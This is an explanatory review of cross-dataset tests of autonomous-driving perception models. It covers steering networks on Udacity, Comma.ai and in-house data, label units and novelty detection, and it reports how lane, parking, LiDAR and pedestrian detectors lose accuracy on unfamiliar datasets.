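# Cross-dataset tests of driving perception models: Udacity, Comma.ai and in-house car data

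## What are these datasets, and what does a cross-dataset test measure?

A cross-dataset test trains a model on one dataset and measures its performance on another, gathered separately. In self-driving research, the data are mostly video from a camera behind the windscreen. The test mimics a common practical problem, in which engineers train a model on recordings from one car and then install it in another car, with a different camera, in a different town. A model that did well on the original recordings may do badly there. The failure may also go unnoticed, because a neural network produces an output for every image, however unfamiliar. Some engineers therefore add a novelty detector, a second program trained only on the model's training data, which scores how unfamiliar each new image is.

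In *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020) run cross-dataset tests with three driving datasets. Two contain real road driving and come from Udacity, an online-education company, and Comma.ai, a self-driving company. The third comes from a model car that the researchers drove around an indoor course at Yale University.

### Steering from a single image

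All three datasets serve one task, which is to predict a human driver's steering angle from a front-camera image taken at the same moment. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this "end-to-end" approach with the modular systems that most of the industry uses, in which separate programs perceive the surroundings, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end model learns by imitation. Training adjusts it until its predicted angles come close to the driver's. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small network described by Dean Pomerleau in 1989 that kept a car in its lane on public roads. The chip maker NVIDIA revived it in 2016 with a much larger convolutional network.

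A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across an image. Each grid responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns such as a lane line. The steering network of Chen and colleagues takes an image 160 pixels wide and 60 high, passes it through five convolutional layers and three further layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, and ends in one output unit. Training minimises the mean squared error

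L = (1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where p(xᵢ) is the model's angle for image i, yᵢ is the driver's angle and n is the number of images. Most papers report the square root of this quantity (RMSE), which has the same unit as the angle. Because of the squaring, one large mistake costs more than several small ones.

A steering RMSE means little unless you know how much the road curves, because cars mostly drive straight. In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) scored a rule that predicts zero for every image in Udacity's test clip. Its RMSE was 0.2077, compared with 0.1604 for their reimplementation of NVIDIA's network and 0.0637 for their own network. A model that has learnt nothing useful about a new dataset can therefore still show a modest error on it if the roads are straight enough.

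### The three collections

| | Udacity | Comma.ai (2016) | Yale in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Road car | Acura ILX 2016 | Model car |
| Place | Mountain View and other California roads | Mostly highway, some city | Indoor course |
| Camera | Three near the rear-view mirror | One Point Grey camera on the windscreen | One on the front of the car |
| Image size (width × height) | 640 × 480 | 320 × 160, from the middle of a larger frame | Original size unstated; 160 × 60 at the network's input |
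| Light | Day and evening, sunny and overcast | Day and night | Indoor |
| Full size | 404,916 training and 5,614 test frames in the steering challenge | 7.25 hours in 11 videos | Unstated |
| Amount in the 2020 Yale study | Over 45,000 images | A subset of about the same size | Unstated |
| Labels | Steering angle, torque, speed, GPS | Steering angle, speed, GPS and motion sensors | Steering angle |

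Udacity set out in 2016 to build an open-source self-driving car and released its recordings in batches that vary considerably, several of them for public competitions. Udacity's *Self-Driving Car* (2016), an early description of the project, lists a sunny drive of under 13 minutes on 29 September and an overcast drive of nearly an hour on 3 October. A batch from the following week contains three hours of daytime driving on highways and in the city (Udacity, 2016). For another batch, Udacity sent a car from its office to San Francisco and back along El Camino Real on a sunny afternoon and evening. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, describe five clips with direct sun, heavy shadow, steep climbs and turns so tight that the centre camera captures little of the road.

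Papers also count these data differently. Du and colleagues report 101,397 training frames, whereas Chi and Mu report 404,916. Du and colleagues used five clips totaling 28 minutes, or roughly 33,900 moments at 20 frames a second. Their total must therefore count the three cameras separately. Chi and Mu count each moment once. They list what appears to be the same batch at 33,808 frames and add two larger batches. The Yale study's figure of 45,000 matches neither total, and the study does not list its clips. Two papers that both report training "on Udacity" may therefore have used footage of different roads in different light.

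Comma.ai's data are more uniform. Santana and Hotz (2016) released them in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, alongside a model that predicts future video frames. The camera recorded 20 frames a second, while the car's sensors logged speed, steering angle, position and motion. Biasini, Hotz and colleagues describe the contents as "largely highway driving" in *the people's comma*, the notes that accompany the files, and the file names are dated January to June 2016. *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer, 2017) reports that the videos cover both day and night. The 7.25 hours of video come to about 522,000 frames, so the Yale researchers kept less than a tenth of them. They do not report which frames they kept, and a subset without night driving would be rather different from the full dataset.

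The in-house recordings are the least documented of the three datasets. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019), an earlier study by the same group, describes an indoor racing environment whose surroundings vary more than the hallways in previous model-car experiments but less than Udacity's roads. The 2020 paper adds that the scenery is much plainer than Udacity's and that the lane markings resemble those in the Comma.ai images. Neither paper states which camera was used or how many recordings were made, which limits what other researchers can check.

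Both public names can cause confusion. Udacity also published a driving simulator for its students, and Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017) describes how users steer a car around a virtual track to collect images and steering angles. The road recordings have the same form, so a paper that mentions "Udacity data" may mean either. Udacity separately released object-detection images with boxes around cars and pedestrians. Roboflow's *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020) reports that the original lacked thousands of labels.

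Comma.ai published a second dataset, comma2k19, two years after its first. *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) presents over 33 hours of driving on a 20-kilometre stretch of California's Highway 280, recorded in a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4 with a Sony image sensor. The Yale study used the 2016 release.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

An image is in-distribution for a model if it comes from the same source as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The same frame from Comma.ai's Acura is therefore in-distribution for a network trained on the other Comma.ai videos and OOD for one trained on Udacity's.

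Data can become unfamiliar in two main ways. Covariate shift is a change in how scenes look while the kinds of object in them stay the same. Udacity's overcast drive would be a covariate shift for a model trained only on the sunny one, and so would a new camera on the same road. Semantic shift is a change in what is in the scene. Tampuu and colleagues mention a ball that rolls into the road, which is a semantic shift if no training clip contains a ball, even when the light and camera are unchanged. The two shifts can overlap. Snow changes the brightness and colour of a road, but it also hides the lane markings. Moving from Udacity's roads to the Yale course combines both shifts, because the light is different and an indoor setting replaces the hills and sky.

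Researchers in end-to-end driving use the similar phrase "distribution shift" for a separate problem. Tampuu and colleagues explain that when a model controls a car, its small errors carry the car to positions the human driver never visited, such as the edge of the lane. The model has no examples of how to recover from there. Tests on recorded video cannot reveal this problem, because the model's output has no effect on the next frame.

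### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers can arrange cross-dataset results in a transfer matrix, a table with one row per training dataset and one column per test dataset. Let E(A,B) be the steering error of a model that learnt from dataset A, measured on test images from dataset B. With Udacity (U), Comma.ai (C) and the in-house data (I), the matrix has nine cells:

| Training data | Test on Udacity | Test on Comma.ai | Test on in-house |
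|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity | E(U,U) | E(U,C) | E(U,I) |
| Comma.ai | E(C,U) | E(C,C) | E(C,I) |
| In-house | E(I,U) | E(I,C) | E(I,I) |

The diagonal cells hold the ordinary results, where training and test images come from the same dataset. The other six cells hold the cross-dataset results. Each pair of datasets needs two tests because transfer may work better in one direction than the other. Training on varied roads may prepare a model for plain ones, but the reverse seems less likely.

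A reader can compare cells along a row (one model on different test sets) or down a column (different models on the same test set), and the two comparisons can disagree. For example, a hypothetical model trained on Udacity might have an error of 6 degrees on Udacity and 5 degrees on Comma.ai, so it seems to do better on Comma.ai. But if a model trained on Comma.ai has an error of 2 degrees on the same Comma.ai images, and always predicting zero gives an error of 5 degrees, then the Udacity model is no better there than always predicting zero. The column comparison is safer for most purposes because the row comparison also reflects differences in how difficult the test roads are.

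The diagonal can also mislead. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so if frames from one drive are in both the training and test data, the test becomes too easy. E(C,C) then looks better than it should, which exaggerates every loss measured against it. Eraqi and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier study that cut random 5% chunks out of each Comma.ai video, and they held back two whole videos instead. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* that Comma.ai never published an official training/test split, and they chose 5% chunks themselves.

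Even a careful matrix does not explain a loss in performance, because changing the dataset changes many things at once. Udacity and Comma.ai differ in the car, the camera and its position, the mix of city and highway driving, and the hours of the day. Their labels may also differ in units or in how the car measures the angle. Udacity's frames have a width-to-height ratio of 4:3 and Comma.ai's of 2:1, while the Yale network takes 8:3, so the two sets must be cropped or squashed by different amounts to fit. Datasets can also contain mistakes. Udacity's *Challenges 2 & 3* warns that the left and centre cameras were "accidentally swapped" in one batch for the steering competition, so a program that loads the "centre" images gets a view from the side.

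The comma2k19 recordings come close to isolating the effect of the vehicle, because Schäfer and colleagues put the same type of recording device in both cars and drove the same stretch of highway. The three datasets in the Yale study don't let researchers isolate any single factor this way.

### Two separate questions

A cross-dataset test can measure both whether the driving model still works on new data and whether a novelty detector flags the data as new. For the steering model, the experimenter compares each predicted angle with the angle the human driver chose. For the detector, the correct label depends only on which dataset the image came from, so every image from another dataset should count as novel, even if the model steers well on it.

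Chen and colleagues made this distinction in 2019. They aimed to decide whether an image resembles the training data, and noted that a model may give a correct output for an image that does not. A car on an unfamiliar but easy road will then raise an alarm and perhaps slow down unnecessarily. It is more dangerous when the model steers wrongly on an image that the detector classifies as familiar.

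Their 2020 paper tries to bring the two questions together with a detector that estimates steering error, but its comparison of the three datasets tests only the detector. For each of the six ordered pairs of datasets, the results table gives the share of foreign images that each of five detection methods marked as novel. The table does not report steering errors, so readers cannot tell how well the Udacity model would have steered Comma.ai's Acura.

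## How well do steering models work on driving data they were not trained on?

Evidence on how well steering models transfer to other datasets has to come from work other than the Yale study. Many steering papers report results only for models trained and tested on the same dataset. Even those scores vary widely, partly because researchers choose their test frames differently.

### Scores within one dataset

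On the Comma.ai videos, Eraqi and colleagues reached a steering-wheel angle RMSE of 14.93 degrees in 2017. A year later, Hou and colleagues reported 0.98 on the same videos, apparently also in degrees. Their network was more elaborate, but their test was also easier.

The 5% chunk that Hou and colleagues held out of each video lasts about two minutes on average. At 20 frames a second, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) moves 75 centimetres between frames, so the frames at either end of a chunk are near-duplicates of frames in the training data. This overlap is called leakage. Even a frame in the middle of a chunk is within about a minute of training frames that show much the same road, weather and traffic. A network can therefore score well by reproducing the steering angles that went with similar images, even if it would fail on another road. Choosing single test frames at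 random is worse, because nearly every test frame then has a training frame just before or after it.

Eraqi and colleagues avoided this by testing on two held-back videos, which contain an hour of driving, balance day and night, and differ from the training drives in location and conditions. Their version of NVIDIA's network had an RMSE of 23.30 degrees on this test. A 152-layer network first trained to recognise everyday objects had an RMSE of 17.77 degrees. Adding a memory of the previous five seconds and encoding the angle differently reduced this to 14.93 degrees.

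Leakage probably explains only part of the fifteen-fold difference between the two papers. Hou and colleagues also discarded every frame recorded below 15 metres per second to remove faulty steering readings. This would also have removed the sharpest turns, which drivers take at low speed. Neither paper tested the same network on both kinds of split, so the separate contributions of leakage, speed and network design are unknown.

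Udacity's steering competition supplied a separate test clip, which prevents this kind of leakage in the final scores. However, the clip's 5,614 frames cover less than five minutes of driving, so a few difficult bends can determine which network scores best.

### Tests on other datasets

In *Improving Generalization of Transfer Learning Across Domains Using Spatio-Temporal Features*, Akhauri, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested steering networks on several datasets not used in training. They first trained a network on images of a virtual town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They then copied its weights into a second network of the same design and trained that one on Udacity's data.

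Their network reads a sequence of frames and carries a memory from one to the next. The researchers expected the movement of cars and lane lines to change less between datasets than colour or sharpness does. They also gave a tenth of the second-phase data extra image channels that mark edges and the areas that most influenced a separate image classifier. They compared the network with their earlier one, which has no memory of previous frames. The table gives the mean steering error of both networks in degrees.

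| Test data | Kind of data | Earlier network | New network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, another town | Simulator | 3.21 | 1.9 | 40.8% |
| DeepDrive | Simulator | 3.8 | 2.9 | 23.7% |
| Udacity | Used in training | 5.2 | 4.3 | 17.3% |
| Audi | Unseen road data | 6.3 | 5.6 | 11.1% |
| Waymo | Unseen road data | 7.2 | 6.1 | 15.3% |
| Honda | Unseen road data | 6.9 | 5.9 | 14.5% |

The largest reduction that Akhauri and colleagues report on unseen road data is 15.3%, for Waymo. They also claim a reduction of up to 23.7% on unseen real-world data, but that figure is for DeepDrive, a simulator.

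The new network's error rises from 4.3 degrees on Udacity to between 5.6 and 6.1 on the three unseen road datasets. The earlier network's error rises from 5.2 to between 6.3 and 7.2. The new network steers more accurately on every dataset, but both networks' errors rise by about 1.6 degrees on average when the data change.

The rise of 1.6 degrees is a comparison along a row of the transfer matrix, so it may be less mild than it seems. Akhauri and colleagues did not train a network on the Audi, Waymo or Honda data, and they did not score a rule that always steers straight ahead. If the Honda roads are mostly straight, an error of 5.9 degrees there could be no better than that rule's. The paper also describes the experiment inconsistently. The table's heading gives the errors as percentages while the text defines them as degrees, and the caption describes the Udacity data as simulated and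 as the source for both training phases. The paper does not explain how the researchers put the steering labels of different cars on one scale.

The same researchers also tested transfer on a simpler task, classifying clips of 15 images as "collision" or "safe". After training only on CARLA, the new network classified 91% of clips correctly in another CARLA town, 85% in DeepDrive and 81 to 82% in three sets of real footage. The earlier network fell from 71% in the CARLA town to 59% on YouTube clips. The researchers also measured how similar the network's internal features for each test set were to those for the training town. Across all five sets, the less similar the features were, the less accurate the earlier network was. In two of the real sets, though, the collisions came from YouTube and much of the safe driving came from Audi or Honda, so differences in picture quality may have raised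 or lowered the scores.

How much accuracy a steering model loses on new data depends on the network as well as the data. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks from Udacity's competition, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, all trained on Udacity footage. They generated simulated drives and matched 92 of them to stretches of Udacity's test clip with similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the mean error on the simulated images was within 0.1 of the error on the real ones (on the dataset's own scale) in more than 95% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, this was true of only 66% of the pairs, and in all the others it did worse on the simulated images. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur relied on the texture of real images, while Autumn avoided this by first computing how the picture moves between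 frames.

Some papers use both Udacity and Comma.ai data without testing transfer between them. Hou and colleagues trained and tested a separate copy of each network on each dataset. Komanda's design had an RMSE of 2.72 when trained and tested on Udacity, and 1.84 when trained and tested on Comma.ai.

*Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmedov, Yi and Sui, 2021) also kept the Udacity and Comma.ai data separate, and its "Udacity" data came from the student simulator. Within each source, the researchers tested networks on conditions that differed from the training data. They trained on the simulator's lakeside track and tested on its jungle track, then trained on sunny Comma.ai videos and tested on cloudy and night-time ones. They compared a network like NVIDIA's with several that added a small recurrent part, wired like a roundworm's nervous system. The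 plain network had slightly lower error in training, but the best roundworm version had 6.57% lower squared error on the jungle track, 5.80% lower in cloudy weather and 34.05% lower at night. The network that does best on familiar data therefore may not do best on new data. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers compared several versions and quoted the best one for each test.

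All these networks date from 2021 or earlier. The driving models of 2026 are much larger and are trained on far more data, so the errors above may not apply to them.

### Different cars, different labels

Part of a cross-dataset error may have nothing to do with what the network sees. On a bend of constant radius, a car's front wheels must point inwards by an angle that depends on its wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. The steering wheel turns further than the road wheels, by a factor called the steering ratio. At low speed the driver's angle is

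steering-wheel angle = steering ratio × arctan(wheelbase / curve radius)

Udacity's own car was a Lincoln MKZ, according to the *Udacity Term 3 Final Capstone Project*, a student team's documentation. ROS's *dbw_mkz_can*, a software package for controlling that model electronically, uses a wheelbase of 2.85 metres and a steering ratio of 14.8. Auburn University uses the same values in its model of the car. For the 2022 version of Comma.ai's car, the ILX, Acura lists a wheelbase of 105.1 inches (2.67 metres) and a ratio of 15.3, and the 2016 car has the same values. For a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the formula gives:

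- Lincoln MKZ: 14.8 × arctan(2.85 / 100) = 14.8 × 1.63° = 24.2°
- Acura ILX: 15.3 × arctan(2.67 / 100) = 15.3 × 1.53° = 23.4°

A dataset can store this angle in several forms:

| Label for the 100-metre bend | Lincoln MKZ | Acura ILX |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel angle in degrees | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Steering-wheel angle in radians | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Angle as a fraction of 190° | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Angle as a fraction of 25° | 0.97 | 0.94 |
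| Inverse radius (1/metres) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The two cars differ by only 0.8 degrees, because the Acura's higher steering ratio partly makes up for its shorter wheelbase. This is still more than the mean absolute error of 0.70 that Hou and colleagues reported on Comma.ai. A model that had learnt the Lincoln's angles perfectly would therefore exceed that error on this bend in the Acura, even though it judged the road correctly. On a 30-metre bend, the difference between the cars grows to 2.5 degrees. Inverse-radius labels remove this difference because they describe the road rather than the car.

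Mistakes in units and signs cause much larger errors. Suppose a model correctly outputs 0.42 radians for the Lincoln and a test program compares this with the Acura's label of 23.4 degrees. The apparent error is 23.0, almost the same as for a model that always outputs zero. Sign conventions also vary. ASAM's *open_simulation_interface* (2022), an industry standard for driving simulation, makes left turns positive, while Ul Haq and colleagues describe right turns as positive in Udacity's data. If a test program does not correct for this difference, a correct prediction on this bend appears wrong by about 48 degrees.

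Researchers have read Udacity's labels in conflicting ways. Ul Haq and colleagues took a label of 1 to mean 25 degrees, following an earlier paper, but noted that they could not find the unit stated. Du and colleagues described the labels as inverse turning radius, the convention of NVIDIA's research car. A third reading is radians of steering-wheel angle, the unit used by the *SteeringReport* message in *dbw_ford_msgs*, a set of ROS control messages for the Lincoln MKZ.

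The published scores suggest that the steering labels are in radians. Chi and Mu report an RMSE of 0.2077 for always predicting zero. If the labels were inverse radii, that would correspond to a turning radius of under 5 metres, but even the smaller Acura needs about 5.6 metres to turn. Komanda's competition RMSE of 0.048 equals 2.75 degrees if the unit is radians, but only 1.2 degrees on the 25-degree reading. Hou and colleagues measured 2.72 degrees, close to the radian figure, when they ran Komanda's code on the same test clip.

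Speed also affects the label. At higher speeds the tyres slip sideways in a bend, and the driver has to turn the wheel further. With Auburn University's figures for the Lincoln's mass and tyres, the standard correction for slip at 15 metres per second is equivalent to adding 0.95 metres to the wheelbase. This raises the steering-wheel angle for the 100-metre bend from 24 to about 32 degrees. The difference matters for transfer between Udacity's winding roads and Comma.ai's highways, where drivers take similar bends at different speeds. In some cars the steering ratio also changes as the wheel turns, according to the documentation of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system.

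Engineers can keep these differences out of the network by having it predict the path and a separate program convert that path into steering for a particular car. Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, includes a program that relates steering to curvature. *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model* shows that this program accounts for speed and the sideways tilt of the road, and that openpilot can update the steering ratio and tyre stiffness it uses. Comma.ai also released *comma-steering-control*, a set of one-minute recordings sorted by type of car, which engineers can use to model how each type responds to steering.

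*comma1M*, a later Comma.ai dataset, would allow a much broader transfer test than the 2016 videos. It contains one-minute video segments from users' own cars, recorded with four generations of Comma.ai devices whose cameras differ in resolution and field of view. Researchers could train a model on video from three generations and test it on the fourth.

### Recorded frames and closed-loop driving

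Even with correct labels, steering error measured on recorded frames may be a poor predictor of whether a car would stay in its lane. Eraqi and colleagues point out that 20 degrees at the steering wheel amounts to only about one degree at the road wheels. But if a one-degree error at the road wheels persists on a straight road, the Acura follows a curve with a radius of about 153 metres and is 1.3 metres off its line after 20 metres. If the error instead switches between left and right at every frame, the RMSE is the same but the car stays almost on its line.

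In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers the car and so determines the next image, which isn't the case with recorded video. Ul Haq and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their three Udacity networks, using 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads and weather. A network passed the recorded-video test if its mean error was below 0.1, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre.

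| Network | Passed both | Passed recorded frames only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The test on recorded frames and the closed-loop test gave conflicting results in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the network passed on recorded frames but left its lane in the closed loop. In one scenario, the error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre as small errors accumulated. In the two exceptions, the network failed on recorded frames but passed in the closed loop, where the road was too short for the drift to reach the limit.

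A large error on recorded frames was therefore a reliable sign of a problem, but a small error was only weak evidence that the model would steer well. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which testing on recorded frames would be enough. No rule they found predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy.

Their reading of the labels may have affected the closed-loop results. If Udacity's labels are in radians, the simulated car turned by a different amount from the one the networks had learnt, which may have caused some of the lane departures. Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, cite earlier work by Codevilla and colleagues, who also found that errors on recorded data correlate poorly with driving quality. Klingner and colleagues explain that researchers usually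 cannot try out a model in a real test car, so many have moved to simulators such as CARLA. However, models that learn from simulated images often do poorly on real ones.

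## What do lane, parking and object detectors lose on a new dataset?

A steering model gives one number per image, but a detector has to find objects and mark where they are. It can report an object that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The F-measure combines the two:

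F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F is close to zero if either precision or recall is, so a detector cannot score well by reporting almost everything or almost nothing. A report counts as correct only if it overlaps the labelled object closely enough. Most researchers measure the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Identical outlines have an IoU of 1.

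### Parking slots and lane lines

*Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues at Ford, 2020) tests two detectors on unfamiliar data. The first marks empty parking slots in images from a car's side cameras. The researchers trained it on 3,545 of 5,907 images of a car park in Dearborn, then tested it on the rest and on 602 images of a car park in Palo Alto. All the images were taken in bright daylight. The detector's F-measure was 91.4% in Dearborn but 0% in Palo Alto, where all 252 of its detections were wrong.

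The Dearborn score is probably a little too high, because the training and test images show the same car park and the researchers kept the version of the network that did best on those test images. The score of zero comes from a single small car park, so it doesn't show how often a detector would fail this badly elsewhere. The researchers also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. The number of false positives ranged from 3 to 920 depending on the setting, but the detector never found a slot correctly.

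The second detector finds lane lines in images from a front camera. Jaipuria and colleagues used two public datasets. CULane has 88,880 training images of city, country and highway driving in varied weather and light. TuSimple has 3,268, all of daytime highway driving. The table gives the F-measures.

| Training data | Test on CULane | Test on TuSimple |
|---|---|---|
| CULane | 60.9% | 49.8% |
| TuSimple | 3.2% | 85.6% |

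The CULane model loses 11 points when tested on TuSimple (from 60.9% to 49.8%), while the TuSimple model loses 82 points when tested on CULane. Part of this difference arises because TuSimple is an easier test. When both models are tested on the same dataset, the one trained on the other dataset trails by 36 points on TuSimple (49.8% against 85.6%) and by 58 points on CULane. The asymmetry is smaller by this measure but still large, since the CULane model reaches 58% of the TuSimple model's score on TuSimple, while the TuSimple model reaches only 5% of the CULane model's score on CULane.

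Jaipuria and colleagues attribute the TuSimple model's failure to the size and variety of its training set. These causes are hard to separate, because CULane is both more varied and 27 times larger. TuSimple lacks night images, for example, and the model scored 0.2% on CULane's night images. But the lack of night images can't fully explain the failure, because the model scored only 3.2% across all conditions. The image format may also have contributed, because the researchers trained the two models on images of different widths, then shrank or padded images from the other dataset to fit.

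### When the asymmetry disappears

A newer study shows how much the difficulty of the test set can matter. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, tested three detectors that combine a camera with radar to locate cars, pedestrians and cyclists. They used two datasets, View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet. Their score is average precision (AP), the standard measure for object detectors. A detector attaches a confidence to each report, and AP averages its precision over the levels of recall that result from accepting less and less confident reports. The mean over all classes of object is mAP. For a detector called BEVFusion, the mAP scores in per cent were:

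| Training data | Test on View-of-Delft | Test on TJ4DRadSet |
|---|---|---|
| View-of-Delft | 49.3 | 22.0 |
| TJ4DRadSet | 32.1 | 35.5 |

The model trained on View-of-Delft loses 27 points when tested on TJ4DRadSet, while the model trained on TJ4DRadSet loses only 3 when tested on View-of-Delft. Almost all of this difference comes from View-of-Delft being the easier test, rather than from TJ4DRadSet being a much better training set. On TJ4DRadSet, the model trained on the other dataset reaches 62% of the score of the model trained there, and on View-of-Delft it reaches 65%. The other two detectors also reached 60 to 63% in both directions.

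Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained one standard detector on each of two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, and tested it on the other. The mAP (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. According to the table's headings, the model trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes, and the model trained on Cityscapes scored 0.025 on BDD100K. In the paper's discussion, the scores are the other way round. The headings are probably right, because they fit the abstract's claim that the worst failures occur when a model moves from a narrow dataset to a general one. If so, the result resembles the lane test, since BDD100K includes night, rain and snow and Cityscapes is much more uniform.

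### What synthetic images recovered

Jaipuria and colleagues tried to make up for missing variety with synthetic images. They used a game engine to simulate car parks and highways under changing sun, shadow, traffic and wear of the painted lines. They also used a generative network to make a second version of each image that looked like a real photograph. The synthetic images replaced real ones, so the training set stayed the same size and any gain could not come from more data. They varied the synthetic share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The table gives the F-measure of the best mixture of each kind.

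| Training → test | Real images only | With simulated images | With photo-like images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearborn → Palo Alto | 0% | 11.6% | 32.4% |
| CULane → TuSimple | 49.8% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| TuSimple → CULane | 3.2% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Using the photo-like images lowered the F-measure only slightly on the original datasets, from 91.4% to 90.2% in Dearborn and from 60.9% to 58.7% on CULane. But the new parking detector was still far from usable in Palo Alto. It found 303 empty slots and made 149 false reports. Its recall of 21.4% implies that it missed about 1,100 of roughly 1,400 empty slots.

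The researchers also altered the real TuSimple images to look cloudy or dark. The cloudy versions raised the F-measure on CULane to 7.5%, the best result from TuSimple to CULane, and the dark ones raised it on CULane's night images from 0.2% to 2.6%. Changing the light in a few thousand highway images evidently could not make up for the streets and traffic they lacked.

The gains in the table are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best mixture by its score on the foreign test images, which an engineer without labelled images from the new place could not do. The simulated images also all show highways by day, as TuSimple does, so the CULane model may have risen from 49.8% to 69.7% because its training data became more like the test data, rather than because it became more varied.

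A third experiment estimated the distance of every point in a single image. Simulated scenes reduced the RMSE from 6.72 to 4.98 metres. The real training and test images both came from KITTI, a German driving dataset, so the experiment tested performance on new streets but not on a separately collected dataset.

### Cars of different sizes

Detectors that don't use cameras also lose accuracy on a new dataset. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested detectors that use only LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. These detectors draw a three-dimensional box around each car. The researchers converted five datasets to one format, trained the detector PointRCNN on each, and tested each trained version on all five. KITTI comes from Karlsruhe, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and the other three from American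 cities. The table gives the AP in per cent for unobstructed cars within 30 metres, where a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.7.

| Training data | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
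| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

The nuScenes detector scores about the same on Lyft (38.2%) as at home (38.1%), but Lyft's own detector scores 87.3%.

The detector trained on KITTI does worst on Waymo, scoring 11.9% against 85.3% for the detector trained on Waymo itself. The main fault is the size of the predicted boxes rather than missed cars. When Wang and colleagues tested detectors from all five datasets on KITTI and relaxed the required IoU to below 0.4, those trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. LiDAR captures only the near side of a car, so a detector has to estimate the full size from the cars in its training data, and car sizes differ between datasets. KITTI's cars were the smallest of the five and Waymo's the largest. The researchers note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pick-up about 5 metres long, while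 Germany's was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres.

A box can fail the test because of a modest error in size. A correctly centred box that is 12% too small in length, width and height fills 0.88³ = 68% of the true box, just under the required 70%. Seen from above, where height does not matter, it fills 0.88² = 77% and passes. This helps explain why the KITTI detector's score on Waymo was much higher when boxes were compared from above, at 45.2%.

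Wang and colleagues then corrected the size of each detected car without changing its position, which raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo from 11.9% to 77.1%. This correction requires the true sizes, so it helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical fix. A practical version needs only the average size of cars in the new place, which an engineer could get from sales or registration records. The researchers resized the cars in KITTI's training scenes by the average difference and trained the detector further, which raised the score to 53.3%. Adding the average difference to the detector's predicted boxes instead raised it to only 16.2%, probably because the detector had already partly adjusted their sizes. Further training on ten labelled Waymo scenes raised the score to 70.9%.

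Newer work still shows losses of this size. In a LiDAR test in *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025), a detector trained on another dataset had an AP of 17.9% for cars, compared with 73.5% when trained on the test dataset's own training data. The figures for pedestrians were much closer, at 34.6% and 41.3%. Pedestrians vary less in size between countries than cars do, but the test was also more lenient for them, with a required IoU of 0.5.

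### Detectors tuned to one benchmark

A detector's design can also suit one dataset too well. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compares specialised pedestrian detectors with general object detectors on two datasets, Caltech from Los Angeles and CityPersons from 27 cities in and around Germany. The table gives miss rates, the percentage of pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false positive per hundred images and one per image.

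| Detector | CityPersons → CityPersons | CityPersons → Caltech | Caltech → Caltech | Caltech → CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, plain | 24.1 | 17.6 | 12.2 | 52.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, tuned for pedestrians | 15.4 | 21.1 | 8.7 | 46.9 |
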